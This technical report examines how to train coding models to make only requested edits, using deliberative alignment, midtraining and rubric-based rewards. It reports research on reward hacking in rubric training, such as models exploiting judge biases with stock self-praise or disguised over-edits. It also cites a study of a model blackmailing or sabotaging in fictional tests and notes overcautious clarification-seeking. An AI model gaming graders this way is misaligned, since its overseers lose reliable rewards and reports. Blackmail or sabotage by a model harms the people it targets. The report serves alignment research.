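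OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant part of its safety specification in the system prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and filtered them using a reward model with access to the specification. OpenAI deleted the specification from the prompts before fine-tuning the model on the remaining examples, so the model had to learn to recall the text. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to provide part of the reward.

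For the paging bug, the prompt during data collection would contain "make only the changes requested" and the user's request. A good sample of reasoning might run as follows:

> The user reported a missing item in `get_page`. I should make only the changes requested. Removing the `- 1` in the last line restores the item. Renaming `start` and `end` would go beyond the request.

The model would then return patch A. In another sample, it might reason that sensible input checks are part of any good fix and return patch B, and the reward model should reject that sample. The finished training example would be the bare request, the reasoning above and patch A.

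This approach has an advantage for patch C because the reasoning can address whether the helper's error is the same bug, while a preference label reduces the whole judgment to a single number. But the reasoning could also contain a confident wrong answer, and a reward model that applies a narrow meaning of "requested" would keep it.

OpenAI reported that o1 outperformed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a range of safety tests, resisting more attempts to get around its rules while refusing fewer harmless requests. Those models differ from o1 in many ways, including how much they reason, so the comparison can't show how much the specification's text contributed.

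Another difficulty is getting the model to recall the norm when it applies. OpenAI sorted its prompts into safety categories and supplied the matching rules. A request for untraceable payments clearly fits one of these categories, but "fix the off-by-one bug" doesn't look like a question about scope. The norm matters most in ordinary repairs like this one. If the training data paired it only with flagrant cases, such as a model rewriting an entire file, the model might never recall it during those repairs, though this is a conjecture.

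### Documents and reasons

Developers can also teach a model a principle before they train the behaviour. In *midtraining*, they continue the model's original training on documents they choose, usually before it learns to act as an assistant. The documents look like articles, research papers or stories and describe how the model behaves and why. Researchers call the method *model spec midtraining* when the documents explain a model specification.

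A midtraining document for the scope norm could be an invented column about code review:

> Claude was asked to fix a missing item and changed one expression in `get_page`. It considered renaming two variables but decided against it, because a colleague would have had to check every line that used them and nobody had complained about the names.

Patch B appears here only as an option Claude rejected. Later fine-tuning would train the model on the paging request with patch A as the answer. The hope is that the model will apply the document's reasons to edits that no example covers, such as correcting one date in a contract. Anthropic had the same hope when it replaced its earlier list of standalone principles with a constitution that explains its reasons.

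The best evidence that reasons help comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In fictional scenarios where Claude Sonnet 4 could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, it misbehaved in 22% of cases. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated responses with extra text in the system prompt, deleted the text and trained on the results. The most effective text, about uncertainty, honesty and leaving final decisions to humans, lowered the rate to about 3%.

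Both sets of transcripts showed the right behaviour, but those written with the extra text were more likely to explain the ethics behind it. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut all the datasets to the same number of transcripts. The comparison is close to a test with and without a written principle, because the main difference was whether the model had the text when it wrote the data.

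In another dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it using the relevant section of the constitution. Leaving out the rewrite raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%. This ablation removed both the second draft and the constitution's text, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from removing the text alone.

For the paging bug, these results support using a training example in which patch A comes with a sentence such as "I left the other code alone because you asked only about the missing item". It might not work as well, though. Models have already been trained on plenty of text that says blackmail is wrong, and the added reasons may mainly get them to use that knowledge. Over-editing is less widely seen as wrong, because many programmers would call input checks good practice.

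Training on documents can also help. In one experiment, combining texts about the constitution with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports less encouraging results. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar reasoning tasks. Afterwards, the copies still differed as expected on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. On realistic chat tests, which included compliance with the Model Spec, the effects of the good and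 bad documents did not differ consistently, and on agent tasks the three copies scored about the same overall.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's, because OpenAI used fictional scenarios instead of explanations of its specification and gave the models no safety training afterwards. But OpenAI's experiment is probably the better guide for scope-limiting norms, because a coding model goes through a lot of reinforcement learning on code. If the reward depends only on passing tests, patches A and B get the same reward, and nothing in that stage reinforces what the documents taught.

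### How easily examples override documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when later examples disagree with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Documents described AI clerks who follow a charter of fair-allocation rules and ignore the price. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, and tested it on cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest.

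GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of those test cases. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that chose the cheaper crew instead of the charter's choice, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A coding model that says it keeps its edits small may therefore be no more likely to return patch A than one that doesn't.

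Much coding data is ambiguous in the same way. When a user asks for a new function, there is no existing code to leave alone, so the answer fits both a habit of careful, limited editing and a habit of thoroughness. Only edits to existing work distinguish the two. If a few per cent of a developer's examples look like patch B, they might outweigh a large set of documents about restraint. Baines and colleagues measured this effect with crews and prices, but it is unknown whether it would be as strong for edits, or how common such patches are in any company's data.

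They also tested rules that the documents covered but the fine-tuning examples did not. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% with them. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model rose from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. In a version with reinforcement learning, a Gemma 4 model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew anyway, which is a reason for caution about any method that relies on a model recalling its rules.

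Baines and colleagues also ran an experiment with "Python 4", a fictitious dialect in which every line ends with a double semicolon and `Perhaps` is a third truth value alongside true and false. They midtrained models on documents about the dialect, then fine-tuned them on examples that used four of its rules and omitted four others. The models' use of the omitted rules fell during fine-tuning, at every model size. Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing "preserve existing style", and it suggests that documents about style can't replace examples of it. The analogy is imperfect because Python 4 has fixed rules, while a model that preserves style has to pick up a different set from each file. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once, and they expect that leading developers have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

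### Examples that teach too much

A model can learn the wrong lesson from good examples, so adding more examples isn't a complete answer. While training Gemini 3 Flash in 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to teach it "appropriate agency" with examples in which the model asked for clarification when a question was underspecified. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

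A dataset for the scope norm could easily have the same fault. If every request is a small bug and every answer is patch A with a note about the helper, the model might learn to change one line even when the user asks for a complete restructuring, or to add a note to everything. The examples should also include requests for sweeping changes and cases like patch C, in which the right edit goes beyond the line the user mentioned. Google DeepMind's remedy was to have a model search the whole dataset for recurring patterns before training. The team also found it useful to mix the new examples with ordinary ones.

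The form of the training examples also matters. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the earlier misbehaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, which left models poorly prepared for situations involving tools. Adding tool definitions to the chat prompts improved results slightly, even though the tasks didn't require them. By analogy, a model that learned to return patch A in a chat window might still produce patch B when it edits files directly, but none of these experiments tested this.

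### Training a model to follow principles it has not met

All the methods so far teach particular principles. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models to follow whatever principles appear in the prompt. The model writes a draft, checks it against the principles and then gives a final response, all in one output.

Training began with examples of this process, in which GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques and revisions. Each prompt came with 8 to 15 principles drawn from a pool of 125. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model when a judge model preferred the final response to the draft. The reward also depended on how the draft compared with the original model's answer, to keep the model from writing poor drafts that were easy to improve.

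If a company put "make only the changes requested" in its system prompt, the output for the paging bug could contain patch B as the draft, a critique of its new names and checks, and patch A as the final response. During training, this output should earn a high reward, as long as the judge rated A the better patch and the draft was no worse than the original model's.

Bell and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 16 principles not used in training. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, preferred the trained model to the same model with the principles only in its system prompt in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. Against a model explicitly instructed to critique and revise, the trained model won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. One of the five also won about 77% of comparisons with a version trained by constitutional AI. Human annotators generally favoured the new method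 too, though somewhat less often than the judge did.

These are strong results for following new principles, but the principles covered things like friendliness and accessible language, and the prompts were questions and attempts to provoke bad answers. Two tendencies of the trained models could cause problems in editing. They revised their drafts more than 90% of the time, which may be right for provocative prompts but is risky when the draft is already patch A. Their final responses were also about twice as long, on average, as those from explicit critique instructions. Bell and colleagues checked that length didn't explain the win rates, and some of the extra text was useful explanation, but they didn't measure whether the same tendencies would produce larger patches.

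The method works on principles in the prompt, so it helps with a background standard only if someone, such as the company behind a product, writes that standard into the prompt.

### An experiment for the scope norm

None of these studies tests a scope-limiting norm. Kundu and colleagues came closest to the right design, and their method would transfer well to editing. Researchers would collect several thousand requests to change existing code, sample a number of patches for each, discard those that fail the tests, and pair up the rest. A feedback model would then label every pair three times:

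- under "make only the changes requested"
- under a general principle, such as "choose the response the user would want"
- under an unrelated principle of similar length, for example about the tone of the explanation.

The experiment would train a separate copy of the same open model on each set of labels, using several random seeds and keeping everything else the same. A fourth set of labels, made under the norm plus a short explanation of why extra edits cause trouble, would test whether the explanation has any effect beyond that of the norm alone.

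The test prompts should not mention scope. Some would contain planted bugs with a known smallest fix, so that researchers could calculate *excess edit distance*, which is how much more a patch changes the original code than that fix does. Others would resemble the paging bug with its faulty helper, where the smallest edit leaves the program broken, and a few would be requests for a thorough restructuring. A model that had only learned to write short patches would do well on the planted bugs and badly on the rest. If the copy trained under the specific sentence did well on all three kinds of prompt and the copy trained under the unrelated principle did not, the sentence would have changed trained behaviour. If the copy trained under the general principle did equally well, the specific wording would be unnecessary.

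Researchers should then train every copy further with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, rewarding it for passing tests, and measure again. They could also fine-tune on data in which 2% of the examples resemble patch B, to see whether the norm is as fragile as the charter was. A small version of the experiment would not need a large company's resources, since Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter model on only 11,230 conversations.

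## Turning the norm into a rubric criterion and a reward

A developer can also write a scope-limiting norm into the rubric used to grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The norm is then one criterion among several, and most of the others usually reward additions. Nearly all the training experiments so far concern medical, scientific or general chat answers, so they are indirect evidence about editing.

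### From prompt to weight update

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues describe the usual method. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones, and had a stronger model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each. During training, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, graded them.

In one version the judge marks each criterion separately as met or not met, and a weighted sum turns the marks into a reward:

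> r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each *c* is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, each *w* is the criterion's weight, and *k* is the number of criteria. The reward is the share of the available weight that the response earned. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They gave a weight of 0.9 to "pitfall" criteria, which cover errors to avoid and are worded positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so a response earns the points by not making the error. "Makes only the changes requested" would fit this category and count for nearly as much as fixing the bug.

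In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, although a developer can no longer see which criterion lowered a response's rating. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric.

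The rewards then become weight updates through a comparison within each group of responses. Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which calculates an *advantage* for every response:

> advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences within the group affect the advantage, so if all 16 patches contain unrequested changes, they all lose the same points and the penalty cancels out. A yes-or-no criterion also deducts the same points for one new variable name as for a sixty-line rewrite, so unlike a reward computed from edit distance, it can't teach a model that always over-edits to do so a little less.

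### Writing the criterion

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving every prompt the same list of general criteria, such as "response is concise". This did worse than task-specific rubrics, and they attribute this to the general criteria missing what each prompt required. "Make only the changes requested" is also a general criterion, so someone probably has to work out what it means for each task.

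The rubric writer can be a model, if it has good information. On a held-out part of HealthBench, training with model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubric writer could see a reference answer and 32.0% when it couldn't. Training with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. *RubricBench* (2026) reports a persistent gap between judging with models' own rubrics and judging with human ones, with the human ones doing better. For the paging bug, the reference would be a known good patch. Without one, the rubric writer has to guess whether the helper is part of the repair.

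The usual advice on writing criteria is hard to apply to scope. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tells rubric writers to test one thing per criterion, make it true or false, and include all the information needed to grade it. "Makes only the changes requested" lacks that information, because the judge must first decide what the request covers. "Leaves the names `start` and `end` unchanged" is easy to grade but rules out only one of many possible unrequested changes.

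Experts can sometimes predict the additions. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, has negative criteria such as "The response discusses IRC Section 355", for a question where that section of US tax law is irrelevant. Code repairs often add new names and input checks, so a rubric could list those too. A reasonable rubric might therefore have a few specific prohibitions and one general criterion for everything else.

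### Scoring the three patches

Suppose a rubric for the paging bug gives 5 points for fixing the bug, 2 for rejecting bad input and 1 for explaining the change, and deducts *w* points for an unrequested change. All three patches come with an explanation. The tests cover only the first page, so they don't detect the error in the helper. If the judge makes no mistakes and accepts the helper fix as part of the repair, the scores are:

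| Criterion | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rejects bad input | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Explains the change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes an unrequested change | 0 | −w | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 8 − w | 6 |

Dividing by the total weight would not affect the comparison, because it is the same for every attempt at a task.

Patch A beats patch B only if *w* is more than 2. At *w* = 1, patch B scores 7 and patch A scores 6, so training teaches the model to over-edit even though the rubric penalises over-editing. Raising *w* further above 2 makes little difference as long as the judge is always right. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so in a group with two copies of each patch, each A has an advantage of +1 and each B has −1, whether *w* is 2.5 or 5.

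The penalty must be larger when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge catches the violation in patch B only half the time, B loses *w*/2 on average, and *w* must exceed 4 for A to win. If it also flags patch A by mistake 10% of the time, *w* must exceed 5. In general, *w* times the difference between the two rates must exceed 2.

A single group can differ sharply from these averages. In a group of two patch As and two patch Bs at *w* = 5, where the judge catches only one B, the scores are 6, 6, 3 and 8. The advantages are about +0.14 for each A, −1.54 for the caught B and +1.26 for the missed B, so the update reinforces the missed B nine times as strongly as either A. Over many such groups, A still has a slightly higher average advantage than B, but the model also learns from whatever made the missed B hard to spot, such as a comment presenting the input checks as part of the fix.

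Patch C does worst. If the judge wrongly flags the helper fix 30% of the time and *w* is 5, C averages 4.5. Patch A scores 6, and patch B averages 5.5 if the judge catches half its violations. A user who wants every page to be complete would probably prefer C to both.

Increasing the penalty doesn't help, since C averages only 3 at *w* = 10. Even with a perfect judge, C would only tie with A, because the helper earns no points from the tests. A test of the last page would help much more, because A would then lose its 5 points for the fix and score 1, while C would still average 4.5.

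B can outscore A only because the rubric gives it 2 points for rejecting bad input. Without that criterion, A scores 6 and B scores 6 − *w*, so even a small penalty that the judge often misses would favour A. In general, criteria that reward content work against a criterion that penalises additions. Before increasing *w*, a developer should therefore check whether the rubric also rewards the additions it is supposed to discourage. This can easily happen by accident, because rewarding input checks makes sense when the task is to write a new function.

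A large penalty can also discourage a model from attempting difficult bugs. When the model can't fix a bug, a failed repair with added checks scores 3 − *w*, or −2 at *w* = 5, while an untouched file with an explanation scores 1. If the judge sometimes mistakes parts of a failed repair for unrequested changes, the safest response is to leave the file untouched. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes an extreme case in which a model rewarded only for code quality produced empty code or comments. A reward for scope alone would have the same flaw, since an empty patch makes no unrequested changes.

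### Rubrics that mostly reward additions

The imbalance in the example is mild compared with that in real rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify correctness, or require something to be absent, had 8.6%. In HealthBench the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not all the ways it could become bloated or misleading.

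After training on such rubrics, a model met 42.5% of the criteria that require an answer to contain something, up from 27.6%, but its share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With a fairly accurate training judge, three frontier models that used the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while relevance fell by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

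This closely parallels choosing patch B, but it doesn't prove that the imbalance was the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on a version of the rubrics that put more weight on what to avoid, and they acknowledge that their analysis is correlational.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers better evidence about the cause because it compares ways of combining the same criteria. With an ordinary weighted sum, a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on held-out physician criteria, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model answered a question about a baby with a fever in 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. Grouping the criteria so that several had to be met together, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the loss.

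The explanation is the same as for patch B at low *w*. In a weighted sum, a response can make up for one failure by meeting easier criteria. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by +0.3 points, which is within the range for a harmless paraphrase, because no criterion prohibited needless tests.

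Length is only part of the problem. The trained model's answers were four times as long as before, but cutting them by 42% barely changed the physician score. A length penalty would probably be a poor substitute for a scope criterion in editing too, because the shortest fix for the paging function is the workaround that leaves the helper broken.

Training on rubrics doesn't always have this result. When the researchers repeated the comparison for writing tasks, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. Unlike most people who ask for a repair, people who ask for a story may well want more detail.

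Graders can favour thoroughness even when no criterion mentions it. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites research in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the gains from training on human feedback. The review also cites a study that found a bias in GRPO itself that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. For code, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) lists qualities that may sway a grader. It illustrates clear explanation with a snippet that has a comment and an input check, and contrasts it with one that only performs the operation. A judge that associated input checks with clarity would prefer patch B before reading any scope criterion.

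### How accurately judges mark scope

Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible training judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. On the medical prompts, the mistakes were these shares of all verdicts:

| Judge | Marked as met by mistake | Marked as not met by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% |

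These figures can't replace the 50% and 30% in the worked example, because they cover all criteria together. If one patch in ten contains an unrequested change and the judge misses half of them, it is still right 95% of the time on that criterion. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that finding the direction of a judge's errors requires correct labels and separate error rates for each criterion. A reliability statistic for the whole rubric doesn't show that direction. Published error rates for scope criteria are hard to find.

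All four judges were more likely to wrongly mark a criterion as met than to wrongly mark one as unmet. If the same tendency applies to scope, the wording of the criterion determines which patches are misjudged. A judge with this bias would miss violations in patch B if the criterion were "makes only the changes requested", and would wrongly flag patches A and C if it were "makes an unrequested change".

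Negative wording can also confuse a judge, because "met" then means that the response is bad. *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of rubrics, includes an example in its judge's instructions to show that a concise response does not meet the criterion "Is overly verbose". *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, explains the same convention over several paragraphs. Such long explanations suggest that judges get it wrong without them. Positive wording, which Gunjal and colleagues used, avoids this confusion but risks missing more violations.

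If a single criterion combines everything, such as "fixes the boundary and changes nothing else", the judge could give patch B full credit just for fixing the boundary. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that all three frontier models rejected. In the largest group, about a third of the total, the criterion had two parts and the judge accepted a response that met only one, even though the grading instructions told it to require every part.

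Another difficulty is that rubric writers tend to give style criteria little weight. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges graded research reports and agreed least on the "nice-to-have" criteria. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.48 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.57 and 0.53 for the two more important levels. "Preserves existing style" would often be a nice-to-have, so its verdicts might be both noisy and lightly weighted.

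More careful wording may not solve this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric's wording made five judges agree more with each other but not more with people. A developer could define "requested" so precisely that every judge flagged patch C, and users might still prefer the patch.

### How models exploit the judge

Judge errors become more serious during training, because the model learns which responses benefit from them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge and scored the model every 20 steps with a stronger one. The score from the stronger judge on HealthBench's hard questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the weaker judge kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within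 600 steps.

The stronger judge could be wrong too, but a fixed bias wouldn't make its score fall while the other judge's score rose. Yang and colleagues point to general criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across prompts. A model can satisfy that criterion every time by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary. A general scope criterion would also recur, and the model might satisfy it with a stock sentence such as "I have kept the changes minimal".

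Some of a judge's biases are easier for a model to find than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge one bias at a time by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature. In training on instruction following, the model began to exploit a preference for certain words at about step 116 and a preference for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, successful answers were slightly more likely than others to contain the favoured words and less likely to contain self-praise. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model finds a bias sooner when the favoured feature accompanies success.

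If patches with input checks and comments also tend to pass tests more often, a coding model might discover a judge's bias toward them early. This is speculative because the finding rests on six training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, and in two other runs the model never exploited the bias.

Moonshot had Kimi K2, a large open model from 2025, score its own answers against rubrics, according to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025). One of the rubrics, which are printed in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), is close to a scope norm and calls for succinct answers without unnecessary detail. The rubrics also prohibit praising the user at the start and explaining why the response is good. The ban on explaining why the response is good should block the stock sentence about minimal changes. It also addresses a real danger. In Wang and colleagues' HealthBench runs,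 the model scored 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise and 47.4 after training without that bias.

Moonshot reports that the rubrics may make the model sound too certain, because they discourage disclaimers such as "this may not be accurate" and reward a single clear answer. For the paging bug, a good response to an unclear request is patch A with a note that the helper may also be wrong. A judge following these rules could penalise the note as hedging or unnecessary detail. A rubric that penalises additions should therefore specify whether this applies to the code or to the message.

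### Rubrics for coding agents

Some code rubrics already include scope. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explores a codebase and writes a rubric for one bug report before a judge grades any patches. Four to eight criteria cover whether the edits are "minimal, local, and sufficient for the fix". A separate group of criteria penalises broad refactoring, mass renaming and weakened tests.

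Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics to choose the best of 16 patches for each of 500 real bug reports. When Qwen3-32B, an open model, wrote the patches, the chosen patch passed the tests 40.6% of the time, compared with 37.1% for the best method without a rubric. Patches that passed the tests often still lost points for excessive edits.

Such deductions are only partly reliable. When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 out of 1, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, mostly because they identified a missed root cause or untested case. The other 46% were faulty, for example because they required one particular fix. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't train a model on these scores, and they name reward hacking as a problem to solve before anyone trains on them.

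*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the faults by telling the rubric writer that any correct solution must be able to meet every criterion. The paper tests the rubrics on 7,291 patches from 15 coding systems and on the human-written patches that originally fixed the bugs. The human patches earned 88% of the weight on criteria about damage to the rest of the code, but only 75% on criteria about where and how narrowly to edit, their lowest score in the four categories.

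Half of those human patches changed seven lines or fewer, so extensive over-editing probably doesn't explain most of the lost points. Some patches may have been too broad, while others may have lost points because the rubric was too strict or the judge made a mistake. Gerek and colleagues can't separate these causes. Still, the 30% error rate for patch C in the worked example seems plausible.

The judge receives the bug report, the patch and the criteria, but not the rest of the code. For patch C, it can't check whether other functions already correct for the error in `page_bounds`. Only the agent that writes the rubric can check this and choose between the criteria "corrects the upper limit in `page_bounds`" and "leaves `page_bounds` unchanged". Access to the code seems to help. When Raghavendra and colleagues had the rubrics written from the bug report alone, the success rate of the chosen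 patches fell by 4.0 points for one model and 1.4 for another.

A rubric writer could choose differently on another day. Gerek and colleagues generated three rubrics for each of 100 tasks, and the same patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between rubrics. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments with the same rubric. Rubric training usually keeps one rubric per task, so if that rubric wrongly forbids the helper fix, patch C loses points at every step, and averaging over more attempts won't correct the error.

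Staying in scope is also only weakly related to passing tests. Gerek and colleagues took pairs of patches for the same bug, one passing and one failing, and calculated how often the rubric scored the passing patch higher. The criteria about damage to other code did so only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, while the other three categories did so 76% to 77% of the time. A failing patch can avoid mass renaming as easily as a passing one, so a reward for passing tests gives a model little incentive to avoid it.

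Other researchers have designed rubrics for training coding agents. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), the criteria can specify which function to change and what to preserve. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a judge scores each of an agent's actions, and a quarter of the score is for avoiding errors, repetition and low-value steps. An agent that edits efficiently could get full marks for that quarter and still edit too much. Both rubrics combine scope with other qualities, so a higher total wouldn't show that the model had learned to stay within scope.

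There is even less evidence on style. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes Themis, a set of models trained to score code on qualities including readability and maintainability. The reviewers found no well-documented study that used such a model as a reward and then measured those qualities independently.

MPCoder trains one model to write Java in each user's own style. It raised a style score from 46.29 to 66.18, but the share of correct programs on a separate test fell from 30.49% to 26.18%. MPCoder learns from examples rather than a rubric, so this is only a hint that style and correctness can conflict.

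### Repairing the reward

A better judge is the most direct remedy. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the credit a model had gained since the last check was undeserved. During medical training, that share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The better judge also more than halved the decline in overall quality. But a better judge can't add criteria that the rubric lacks, and patch B would still get the 2 points for input checks.

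*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes changing how the criteria combine. A model sorts them into two to five groups, and a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, a sentence describing something that forfeits the group's points whatever else the response contains. Under this scheme, recommending a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.8 on the physician criteria, up from 26.0 with the weighted sum but still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Its HealthBench score also rose, from 32.1 to 35.0.

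For the paging bug, the 5 points for the fix could have the failure clause "the patch changes names or behaviour that the request did not concern". Patch B would then score 3, as it does at *w* = 5, and the same mistakes by the judge would do the same harm. The clause helps more in a long rubric, where a model could otherwise offset a fixed penalty with further additions in the same group. Grouping also requires care. If "fixes the bug" and "rejects bad input" were in one group, patch A would lose its 5 points for the fix because it lacks input checks that nobody requested, and would keep only the 1 point for its explanation.

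Grouping also seems to conflict with the finding that judges often accept a two-part criterion when only one part holds. A developer could avoid this problem by having the judge mark each criterion separately, then using a short program to award a group's points only if all its criteria hold. The researchers had the judge give one verdict per group, so this variant would need its own test.

Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut always earns a reward. Late in training, dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's score from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions.

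Randomly removing criteria could backfire when only one criterion expresses the scope norm. Yang and colleagues always keep at least three criteria, so the paging rubric would lose one of its four at each step. Whenever it lost the scope criterion, patch B would outscore patch A by 8 to 6. A developer could avoid this by always keeping that criterion.

Developers can also look for faults before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial testing to repair rubrics in advance, on the grounds that most other remedies leave the faulty criteria unchanged. In a simple version for editing, developers would score patches A, B and C by hand and check that the rubric ranks them as users would, which would reveal the unwanted 2 points.

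A reward can also combine tests with a rubric. A survey of rubric methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes a study in which combining checkable rewards with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. For repairs, tests that cover every page could check whether the bug is fixed, so the judge would only need to consider the additions.

### Measuring whether the model has absorbed the criterion

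A rising reward doesn't show that a model has absorbed the written criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that comes closer. They sample ten responses to each question with the rubric in the model's prompt, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. A smaller difference means that the model's behavior without the rubric is more like its behavior with it.

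In their four main training runs, this measure correlated with the score from the three frontier judges at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak training judge, the measure stopped improving partway through, while that judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end.

Researchers could adapt this to a single sentence, "make only the changes requested". They would train one copy of a model with the scope criterion and another without it, then sample patches from each with the sentence in the prompt. For each copy, they would measure the gap between how probable its patches are with the sentence and without it. A smaller gap in the copy trained with the criterion would suggest that training had already taught it to follow the norm. They would also have to check that the sentence changes the other copy's patches, because a model unaffected by the sentence would show a small gap too.

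## Controlled tests on small code repairs

When researchers know the right edit in advance, they can measure over-editing with a formula instead of a judge model. Zhu and colleagues did this by planting bugs in working code. They measured how much leading models over-edit by default, how much adding one sentence to the prompt reduces it, and whether training can reduce it too. Three other studies from 2026 used similar methods. All three found that models over-edit, and the two that trained models found that training helps, but the studies differ on how well the added sentence works.

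### Planted bugs with known fixes

The 400 test problems come from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with correct solutions and tests. Zhu and colleagues used fixed rules to put one or two small bugs into each solution, such as `<` in place of `<=`, a list index shifted by one, or a reversed sort order. They kept an altered solution only if it failed the tests.

The known fixes undo the planted changes. Half of them alter a single *token* (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none affects more than two lines. The functions average about ten lines. This makes the measurements clean, but the tests include no bugs that need a larger edit.

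### Excess edit distance

To compare two versions of a function, Zhu and colleagues remove the comments and formatting and find the smallest number of token additions, removals and replacements that turns one version into the other. They divide this by the number of tokens in the longer version. The excess edit distance, *e*, is then:

> e = distance(broken code, model's patch) − distance(broken code, known fix)

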